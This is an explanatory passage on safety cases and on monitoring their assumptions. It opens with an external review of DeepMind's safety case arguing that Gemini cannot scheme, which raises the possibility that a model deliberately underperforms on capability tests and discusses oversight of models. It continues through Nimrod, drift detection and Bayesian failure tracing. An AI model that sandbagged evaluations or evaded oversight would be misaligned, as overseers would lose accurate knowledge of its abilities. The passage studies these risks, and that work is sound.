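The first premise is that severe harm requires both abilities, which DeepMind based on earlier research and its own analysis of threats. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of them, which DeepMind supported with tests on tasks that stood in for the real abilities. The conclusion follows from these premises, so a critic has to dispute a premise or question what the terms mean, and outside reviewers did both.

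### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted doubts, so that the others' opinions would not influence them. The team then divided up the work of checking the logic, reading the sources DeepMind had cited and weighing the test results. It also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify using the system.

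The reviewers could not tell exactly which system the case covered. In practice, people use a language model together with instructions, memory, tools, monitoring software and staff who approve its work. The reviewers drew their own model of such a system, with eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself. But the other components can make up for what the language model lacks. For example, a language model that can't work out its own situation may find the information in its instructions.

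The environment was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by some teams at DeepMind or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products used by billions. The case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

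The reviewers also found little support for the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had based this premise on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as they are. DeepMind labelled the evidence for the claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked so far.

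They offered two historical counterexamples in which nobody at the company involved needed to hide anything. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

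The CrowdStrike example alone refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital example is weaker, since its loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how often ordinary oversight would stop someone who meant to do harm. DeepMind could have avoided both counterexamples by limiting its top claim to harm through scheming, as most of its text did. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim more broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind.

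The reviewers also objected to the word "or" in the second premise, which meant DeepMind needed to show only that Gemini lacked one of the two abilities. They recommended showing that it lacked both, since a model with one might still do severe harm if its surroundings supplied the other.

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. With E for the results and C for the claim, this is the ratio

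P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose C is the claim that Gemini lacks the stealth to do harm in real use, and E is its poor scores. A capable model could also score poorly if the tests were too hard or too unlike real work, or if it deliberately underperformed. The more likely these explanations are, the closer the ratio is to 1 and the less the scores support C. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported C. They gave no figures because they thought the probabilities were too subjective. They said the exercise was more useful for making them think than for its results.

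DeepMind had listed several of these doubts itself, including that its tests might be too specific and that it had compared the model with very few humans. It still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

They also wanted clearer limits on how long the case remained valid. During the four months that DeepMind meant it to cover, the company's own engineers would be trying to improve its models' planning and grasp of context, which customers want. The case depends on Gemini lacking these abilities, among others. The reviewers therefore asked for a list of events that would trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider group of users or new information about threats. A-12 has such a limit, since it lapses when a new version replaces the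 model.

### How much weight the review deserves

The reviewers also praised the case for its clearly presented argument, thoughtful tests, and unusual openness about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They commended DeepMind for making the tests public, and blamed the gaps on the state of the field rather than on DeepMind in particular. Most developers had published nothing detailed enough for outsiders to examine this way.

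They had very little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Some of what they found missing may therefore exist inside the company. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing Gemini or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which was harsh if it was research.

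The review is weaker evidence for the value of Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield, who helped create the method, took part in the review, and nobody examined the same case with a different method. Many of the concerns already appeared in the notes from the first reading, before the structured work began. Those notes also included a few points that the team never developed, such as the case's assumption that a model either can scheme or can't, with nothing in between. The reviewers had finished studying Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may have helped them notice these points. But a developer with less time could probably get much of the benefit by asking several experienced people to read the case separately and write down their doubts.

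### What AI companies were doing by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the closest comparable work. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and in March 2026 it reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Lessons from External Review* lists the DeepMind reviewers' limited contact with the developer as one of the main differences from METR's work. The DeepMind reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing things that the developer could have handed over. With regular contact, they might have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

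OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make safety arguments harder to construct for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

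A news report in Chinese, Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, which identifies holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. In safety-case terms, the writer of the dissent report is looking for defeaters, and the pause plan is a response to a failed assumption.

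At the time, OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

All the vetoes belong to people inside the company. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, one of whom had helped lead its safety-case programme, wrote an open letter to its oversight committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* urged the company to keep its promise to give outside auditors a permanent place within it, and warned that the dismissals would make staff afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but a dissent report depends on someone being willing to write it. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups,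 including METR.

A safety case applies to one system, but companies also publish general safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the risks of all their advanced models. These frameworks rarely mention assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, one of which was whether a company stated the assumptions behind its "assurance processes", the measures meant to show that a model won't escape human control. DeepMind scored highest, with half marks for mentioning such assumptions without listing them. Meta came second, for acknowledging that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable. The other ten scored 10% or less.

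These scores measure what companies have promised in public, and a company may keep better records than its framework suggests. They also go out of date quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the framework behind its score. The scores are not fully independent of the DeepMind review, because SaferAI produced them and also had a part in the review.

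### The Nimrod Review and the case against safety cases

The people who write a safety case know what conclusion it has to reach. Critics worry that the writers will look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook the rest (confirmation bias), and that everyone else will take a thick document as proof that somebody has dealt with the danger. Their most common example is a British military aircraft.

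On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct, and that this danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

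BAE Systems had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had settled how to deal with them, and more than 30% "unclassified". People on all sides had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

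That last finding is also the main reply to the critics. The Nimrod's safety case failed because people did it badly, and Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and improve them. The Review recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind writers to look for danger, and keeping them short enough for the people who run the aircraft to read and use. But this reply is only partly convincing. If people often do safety cases badly when they are busy and already believe the system is safe, the method has a practical weakness, and AI developers racing to release a model are in much the same position.

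Another reply is to assign someone to argue the opposite. In their counter-cases, the DeepMind reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from Leveson and considered it a powerful way to counter the authors' bias. OpenAI's dissent reports also put it into practice. A list of defeaters helps too, because it lets readers count the doubts. Counting the Nimrod's open hazards, for example, would have shown that the work was unfinished.

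Outside review is the third reply, but it can be done badly. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, for approving work it had not properly checked. The DeepMind reviewers were much more thorough, but they had no say in whether Google used the model. They also worried that publishing their criticism might discourage developers from releasing safety cases. Their review is good evidence that outsiders can find a weak assumption by reading only the published argument. Whether the developer acts on such a finding depends on who has the authority to stop a release. A published safety case can name that person, as A-12 names the chief medical officer.

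## Checking the assumptions while the system is in use

An assumption can be true when a team releases a system and false a year later, so someone has to keep checking it. Entry A-12, the assumption that patients with equal predicted costs are about equally ill, already has a quarterly test, an owner and a planned response. A team with many such entries also has to decide which ones to watch, which data would reveal a change, and how to spot real warnings among false ones.

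### Leading indicators and prepared responses

Leveson proposes a monitoring scheme based on assumptions, borrowing some terms from a method that the research organisation RAND developed for military planning. A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption about safety is weakening or has broken, and that someone needs to act. Companies often look for indicators that suit a whole industry, such as a maintenance backlog. Leveson thinks decades of work on these have achieved little, and instead derives indicators from the assumptions behind each system.

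The scheme has four other parts. The examples here are for the university's shuttle bus, whose safety case assumes that it never exceeds 30 km/h:

- A **shaping action** keeps an assumption true. The university could fit a speed limiter.
- A **hedging action** prepares for the assumption to fail. The university could train staff to take over the driving.
- A **signpost** is a foreseeable change that should trigger a planned review, such as a new timetable.
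- **Assumption checking** looks for changes that nobody planned. Someone could read the shuttle's speed logs every month.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers asked for a list of signposts, which are events that would trigger a new assessment.

Leveson wants every indicator to come with the assumption it tests, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions that affected safety. The authority could work only if engineers used it, and they might stop if approvals took too long, so a rise in approval times would be a leading indicator. By contrast, Leveson cites the 600 monthly metrics that failed to predict the accident as an example of data collected in the hope that some of it would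 be useful.

Even a good indicator is useless if people disable or ignore it. The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, where a toxic leak in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history, was supposed to refrigerate the chemical that leaked. When the plant turned off the refrigeration, probably to save money, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. An audit two years before the accident had found many safety devices broken or inadequate, and the company had not made sure they were fixed. Leveson therefore recommends writing the response before the indicator goes off, when people have less reason to explain it away, and perhaps having someone outside the project do the monitoring. A team should also treat any change to an alarm threshold as a change to the assumption record.

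There is some evidence that a structured search finds indicators people consider worth having. Leveson describes a trial of EWaSAP, a related method, at a drinking-water plant. It produced 43 warning signs, of which 37 were new to the plant, and the staff adopted 14. The trial did not test whether those signs predict accidents.

### Why Leveson doesn't rank assumptions by probability

Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail, rather than how likely it is to fail, partly because past probability estimates have been poor. Besides Boeing's estimate for its batteries, Leveson cites five accidents and one near-accident involving large airliners, for which engineers had calculated probabilities of one in a billion or less. In several of these cases, the engineers had decided from the calculation that no specific protection was needed.

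Another reason is that people tend to judge an event unlikely if they can't easily think of a way for it to happen. Engineers often estimate probabilities early in a project, before they have analysed the possible causes, and may then drop the hazards they judged unlikely without ever doing the analysis. Leveson's question has only two answers, possible and impossible, though in practice "impossible" includes extremely implausible events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft.

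Leveson partly accepts the objection that plausibility is just a vague estimate of probability, but replies that a yes-or-no judgement leaves less room for error than a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million. Leveson also accepts that probabilities are less controversial when a system closely resembles earlier ones and plenty of data about them is available. By that standard, a team with five years of logs could reasonably estimate how often a hospital will send records with missing values, but it has no comparable basis for estimating the chance that hospitals will change how they diagnose kidney disease.

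### Matching the check to the assumption

Different assumptions about a trained model need different checks, and some of the answers take much longer to arrive.

| Assumption | Check | When the answer arrives | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs have the expected format and units | Schema and range tests on each record | Immediately | Wrong values that look plausible |
| The people in use resemble those in the training data | Distribution tests on batches of inputs | Days or weeks | Whether a difference does any harm |
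| The model still predicts its label accurately | Comparison with outcomes | After a year, if the label is annual cost | Whether the label measures what matters |
| A feature still has the same relationship with the outcome | Outcomes for the group concerned, such as patients with asthma | When the outcomes are known | Relationships that nobody listed |
| A proxy tracks the thing it stands for | An audit against a separate measurement of that thing | Often months | Errors in the second measurement |

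A schema test checks that each field is present and has the right type, and a range test rejects impossible values. A range test would have caught the heart rates of zero in the pneumonia data. It would not detect a hospital's switch from recording weight in kilograms to pounds, because 150 is a possible weight in either unit.

Distribution tests compare recent inputs with the training data. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers and articles, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that the correct answers are often unavailable while a model is in use, so teams treat a shift in its inputs or predictions as a proxy for a loss of accuracy. This assumes that the two occur together, but a shift can occur without a loss of accuracy, and accuracy can fall without a shift.

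*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives examples of input shifts that did little harm. On four datasets, including ones on hospital readmissions and credit defaults, the inputs changed but accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. Five standard detectors still separated the new inputs from the old with an AUC of at least 0.9. An engineer relying on any of them would have investigated a large shift and found little wrong. That threshold is generous, though, and some hospitals would care about a fall of 4 points.

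Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model perform worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On inputs like those in training, they record how often the model's predictions differ from those of the version that disagrees with it most. The method raises an alarm if disagreement in use is higher than nearly all the recorded values. The versions should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where the data give the model little basis for a prediction.

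One test of the method used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When the model was trained on data from before 2018 and used on later patients, its performance hardly fell and the method raised few alarms. When the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then used on a group that included many patients of other ages, its performance fell clearly, and the method and its competitors all detected the change. Results were much less reliable with small batches. On a heart disease dataset where the model's performance was known to fall, the method detected the drop in 25% of tests with 20 patients and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely between runs.

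*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes other recent methods with the same aim, including one that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. It points out that none specifies how an organisation should respond to an alarm. An entry like A-12 can specify that response.

### What the inputs can't show

A model's predictions can also get worse when its inputs haven't changed. Suppose a hospital stops sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The patients who arrive have the same ages, histories and test results as before, so every check on the inputs passes, but more of those with asthma die.

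The accuracy of a model f in use is

accuracy = Σ P(x) × P(y = f(x) | x)

where x is an input, y is the correct answer, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. Monitoring the inputs reveals P(x) but not the second factor. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, if nothing is known about the model, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine its accuracy only when they also determine P(y | x) in the new setting. They can do this only with the help of an assumption about how the world has changed. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore depends on such an assumption, and none works for every kind of change.

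Nguyen and colleagues state that their monitor's guarantees hold only if the correct answer for any given input is the same in use as in training. This assumption is false in the asthma example. A team that installs the monitor should add this condition to its assumption record.

Waiting for outcomes solves the asthma problem, but acting on the predictions can change those outcomes. If a health plan gives extra nursing to patients with high predicted costs, and the nursing keeps some of them out of hospital, their costs will be lower than predicted. The model may then look inaccurate because the nursing worked. The plan could use patients just below the cut-off, who did not automatically get the nursing, as a comparison group, or offer some places at random.

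Outcome data can't test a proxy if they measure the same proxy. Another year of cost data would not have exposed the fault in the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, so A-12 counts chronic conditions instead.

### How many patients the test needs

An audit of this kind also needs enough patients. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is about

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

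where σ is the standard deviation of the number of conditions and δ is the gap the team wants to detect. The other two values set the error rates. A z₁ of 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and a z₂ of 0.84 gives an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a gap of size δ.

Suppose the averages are near 3.8 conditions and the standard deviation is 3, an illustrative figure slightly more cautious than the 2.5 used earlier. A gap of 10% is then 0.38 of a condition:

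n = 2 × 3² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.38² ≈ 980

So the plan needs about 980 Black and 980 white patients near the cut-off. For a gap of one whole condition, as in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, about 140 in each group are enough.

The smaller plan from the earlier example, with 200 Black and 800 white patients near the cut-off, would almost certainly detect a gap of one condition, but would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a gap of 10%. Even a fairly large plan can have this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues had nearly 50,000 patients, but only about 1,000 of them could have been within one percentile of the cut-off.

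A-12 requires more than detecting a gap, because the assumption counts as true only if the whole 95% interval lies within 10%. If the true gap is 5%, the test needs about 3,900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of passing, four times as many as are needed to detect a 10% gap. Many quarterly tests will therefore end in "undecided", and the plan needs enough doctors to carry out the reviews that A-12 then requires. The plan could also pool data from several quarters, but this would delay detection of a sudden change.

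### False alarms from hundreds of checks

Suppose a team tests 200 features every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing has changed, it gets an average of 10 false alarms a day, or about 300 a month. Engineers who have looked into a few dozen of these may start to ignore the rest or turn off the monitor.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 200 tests then has a 0.025% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%. This makes real changes harder to detect. If A-12 were one of the 200 tests, z₁ would rise from 1.96 to 3.66, and each group would need about 2,500 patients instead of about 980.

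*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off by simulating 30 days of monitoring. The correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive. The study also found frequent false alarms from the population stability index (PSI), a popular measure of shift, on batches of fewer than about 200 records. PSI divides a feature's values into bins and calculates

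PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of recent records in bin i and rᵢ is the share in the reference data. Small batches differ from the reference data by chance, and PSI counts every difference as shift. With ten bins and an alarm level of 0.1, a standard approximation gives a false alarm on about 35% of batches of 100 records, but only 2% of batches of 200.

A team can reduce alarms by testing fewer things. If no recorded assumption depends on a feature's distribution, nobody will know what to do about an alarm that the distribution has changed. The team can log such features for later investigation and save alarms for assumptions whose failure would be serious. It can also choose its measures by experiment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a tool called Augur that introduces artificial shifts before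 release and shows which measures track the resulting loss of performance.

The monitor needs checking too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists ways a monitor can fail, including gaps in coverage, stale data, wrong thresholds and too many alerts. A simple test is to feed it a known bad batch from time to time and see whether anyone responds.

### Safety contracts

Some assumptions are about how often a component fails. A safety contract pairs a guarantee about part of a system with the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat derive contracts from a fault tree by working out how much each failure rate could rise before the whole system missed its target.

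Suppose the university adds a radar to its shuttle, and that the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian if its brakes fail or if the camera and the radar both miss the person. With illustrative rates, the brakes fail for 1 pedestrian in a million, the camera misses 1 in 1,000 and the radar misses 1 in 100. If the two sensors fail independently, the total is

0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

or 11 in a million. If the university tolerates 20 in a million, the camera's miss rate could rise to 1.9 in 1,000, an increase of 90%. The brakes' failure rate could rise tenfold. The camera therefore needs closer attention, and its contract states that the shuttle meets its target as long as the camera misses no more than 1.9 in 1,000, the other rates and the logic of the fault tree stay the same, and the sensors fail independently. The contract also has a version number, so that engineers can see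 when it is out of date.

The next step in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) is to compare these thresholds with data from the system in operation. After 10,000 pedestrians, the university would expect about 10 misses at the original rate and 19 at the limit. A count well above 19 would break the contract. But counting each sensor's misses separately wouldn't test whether the sensors fail independently. If the camera missed people only in heavy snow, and the radar missed the same people, both sensors could keep their original miss rates while the shuttle failed to stop for 1 pedestrian in 1,000, which is 50 times the limit. The university would therefore also have to count the pedestrians missed by both sensors.

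The earlier paper illustrates the method on a hypothetical aircraft braking system. The thesis reports, as a preliminary finding, that contracts can help with maintenance.

A single threshold can also hide a problem that occurs only in some conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, write a separate guarantee for each situation, such as a rainy night. They tested a trained detector on photographs taken from cars and measured its recall, the share of the people present that it found. Recall was 65% both overall and on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. With so few cases, its true recall in those conditions could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, still well below 65%.

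Herd and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one component, gave a distant figure the same weight as a child in front of the car, and could not assess situations that nobody had defined. Each new condition also multiplies the number of situations, so many will have almost no data.

Their method also gives old data as much weight as new data. On clear days the detector found 2,758 of 4,242 people, or 65%. If its recall suddenly dropped to 50%, the estimate would still be 62% after another 1,000 people. A team that uses such a method to detect change should give recent data more weight.

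### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A dynamic safety case uses evidence from operation to update its argument. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends recording, during operation, whether the assumptions behind each claim's evidence still hold.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, put numbers on such an update. Their example is a detector that finds traffic cones at roadworks. For each claim, they divide a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures,

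belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. In operation, a monitor looks at ten video frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the cones within range. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 that the detector is meeting its threshold, and three violations in ten frames lower it to 0.58.

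Herd, Heinemann and colleagues move some belief in the safety claim to disbelief whenever there is a violation, so confidence builds slowly but falls at once. If the method only added these counts to the earlier evidence, belief could rise even after three violations, because the other seven frames were good. The rule is sensible for raising an alarm, but it deliberately departs from the usual rules of probability, so a belief of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the claim is true.

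In the simulations, belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because some were hidden, and then recovered slowly. These results show that the calculation behaves as intended, but not that a fall in belief would warn of an accident on a real road. The simulator had the true position of every cone, whereas a real car usually has no independent way to identify the cones it missed. The method also treats successive groups of ten frames as independent, although a cone hidden in one group is likely to be hidden in the next, so belief may approach certainty too quickly.

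*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists further obstacles for the most advanced AI systems, including too much live evidence to process, arguments that are hard to revise automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards and tools.

These methods have little evidence from long-term use. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to put responsible AI into practice, including monitoring, audits and provenance records, and found few that tested them over long periods in production. The systems they reviewed also rarely connected an alarm to both the record of how the model was built and a person responsible for responding to the alarm.

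## Tracing a failure back to an assumption, step by step

A monitor can show that something has gone wrong, but usually not why. To find the cause, an investigator can start from the assumption record, but they risk blaming a recorded assumption even if nobody wrote down the real cause.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Reproduce the failure.
2. State which requirement the system broke.
3. List the recorded assumptions that the requirement depends on.
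4. Test each of them.
5. Change the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away.
6. Correct the record.

### A very sick patient without a place

Suppose a second health plan buys software like the product Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Its record contains a version of A-12, the assumption that patients with equal predicted costs are about equally ill. But under "grounds" the team wrote only "industry standard", and nobody has run the test. A doctor then complains that a Black patient with heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease has no place in the nursing programme, although several healthier white patients do.

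To reproduce the failure, the investigators run the patient's insurance claims through the model again and get the same low score. They can do this only if the provenance record shows which version of the model produced the score, and from which data. They also check whether the complaint is part of a pattern, because any model that predicts next year's costs will be wrong about some patients, and one bad prediction doesn't mean an assumption is false. They compare all the Black and white patients near the cut-off and find that the Black patients have 26% more chronic conditions on average.

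Next they have to name the requirement that failed, which is that the sickest patients get the places. They could easily choose "the software predicts costs accurately" instead, because the team measures accuracy every day. The software meets that requirement, so they would find nothing wrong.

The "supports" fields lead from this requirement to three entries: A-12 itself, the assumption that medical records are equally complete for both groups, and the assumption that this year's members resemble the people in the training data. The investigators also consider a coding error, which would not be in the record but could produce the same pattern.

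A good early test is easy to run and would give different results for different possible causes. One such test is to check the training data. Black patients in those data should already have been sicker than white patients with the same costs if cost was a bad measure of need from the start, but not if something changed after release. Measuring the gap again next month would be easy but useless, because the gap would still be there under nearly every possible cause.

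To confirm the cause, the investigators train a new model on the same patients with the same settings, changing only the label. If the gap closes, they have good evidence that the label caused it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared three labels.

The investigators mark the entry as false and add the date and the evidence, but keep the old wording so that later readers can see what the team believed. They also search for other models that depend on the same assumption. The new label also depends on an assumption, which needs its own entry and test.

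### The same case as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule shows how far a finding should change the investigators' minds. For each possible cause,

P(cause | finding) = P(cause) × P(finding | cause) / P(finding)

where P(finding) is the sum of the products P(cause) × P(finding | cause) over all the causes. Suppose the investigators look at the training data and find that the gap was already there. With illustrative numbers:

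| Cause | Probability before | Chance of this finding if the cause is real | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False proxy: cost never measured need | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Distribution shift after release | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Coding error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Unrecorded cause | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

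In the third column, a false proxy gets 0.9 rather than 1 because the training data might contain too few Black patients to show the gap clearly. A shift after release and most slips in the scoring program would leave the training data unchanged, so a gap there would be surprising if either were the cause. Nobody can work out what an unrecorded cause would do to the training data, so the 0.3 is a guess that some such causes would have affected it too.

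The confirming experiment adds evidence. Suppose the investigators change the label and the gap closes. They put the chance of this result at 0.9 for a false proxy, 0.3 for a shift, 0.2 for a coding error and 0.4 for an unrecorded cause. The probability of a false proxy then rises from 0.71 to 0.87, and that of an unrecorded cause falls to 0.09. This calculation treats the two findings as independent once the cause is known, which is only roughly true because both use the same medical records.

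People can reasonably object to such numbers, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did, but anyone who doubts a number can change it and see whether the most probable cause changes. If an unrecorded cause had a 0.9 chance of producing the gap in the training data, instead of 0.3, a false proxy would still be the most probable cause after the first update, at 0.54. The calculation also assumes a single cause, so if two might be acting together, the pair needs its own row.

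### Why an unrecorded cause must keep a share

If investigators give a cause a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. This matters most when the recorded assumptions pass their tests.

Suppose instead that the training data show no gap. The investigators then compare this year's patients with the training data and find no important change, then review the code and find no error. The table shows the probabilities after each result. For each cause, the chance of finding no gap in the training data is 1 minus the chance in the first table. The comparison has a 0.1 chance of finding no change if there was a shift, 0.7 if the cause is unrecorded and 0.9 otherwise. The code review has a 0.2 chance of finding no error if there is one and 0.9 otherwise.

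| Cause | At the start | No gap in training data | No change in patients | No error in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False proxy | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Distribution shift | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Coding error | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Unrecorded cause | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

By the end, an unrecorded cause is more likely than not, so the investigators should stop retesting their entries and look for causes they didn't record. For example, a data supplier might have started leaving out claims from certain clinics. If they had allowed only the three named causes, they would now give a coding error a probability of 0.40, the highest of the three, even though a review had just found no such error.

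The right share depends on how good the record is. A team that has often traced failures to things missing from its record should start well above 0.2.

### Backtracking through a safety case

A safety case gives investigators more detailed guidance than a list of entries. Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004), in *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, proposed using it to organise the whole investigation. They start from the premise that a safety-related failure means the safety argument was flawed, and that continuing to use the system without reassessing the argument is dangerous, even if someone has fixed the immediate fault.

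The investigators begin by supposing that the safety case's top claim is false. They work backwards through the argument to find the assumption or evidence that failed to support it, then follow the links to see what else depended on that assumption or evidence, much as in Kelly and McDermid's maintenance procedure. They produce a corrected safety case.

Greenwell and colleagues separate lessons from recommendations. A lesson identifies a part of the argument that has turned out to be false, and nobody may use that part again, in this system or any other. A recommendation suggests a way to repair the argument. Developers often reject recommendations as too expensive or impractical, and after an ordinary accident report, this can mean that the need for change is dropped too. When the lesson is recorded separately, the argument is still known to be flawed even if the developer rejects the suggested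 repair.

Their example is the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 1977 to alert American air traffic controllers to aircraft flying too low. The accidents in the table led to the system or exposed weaknesses in it.

| Accident | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Miami, 1972 | There was no automatic warning. Controllers had to notice low aircraft from the altitudes on their radar displays |
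| Kansas City, 1989 | A configuration error had excluded the area from monitoring |
| Dulles, 1994 | The system had the wrong settings for the runway |
| Georgia, 1995 | It gave four visual warnings, but the controller was busy and not watching that screen |
| Maryland, 1996 | Someone had covered the alarm speaker with heavy paper, apparently because of false alarms |
| Guam, 1997 | Managers had switched the system off over almost its whole area |
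| Houston, 1998 | It had a minimum altitude of 100 feet for the approach, and the correct figure was 402 |

Greenwell and colleagues believe that only the accidents in 1972, 1989 and 1995 taught investigators anything they could not have worked out from earlier ones. After 1972, the implicit safety argument was that an automatic "alert" would be enough to notify the controller. They suggest that if the FAA had written this argument down and had to justify it, someone would probably have asked what counted as an alert and whether a controller looking the other way would notice it.

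### Korean Air flight 801

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, Greenwell and Knight examine why the warning system was off.

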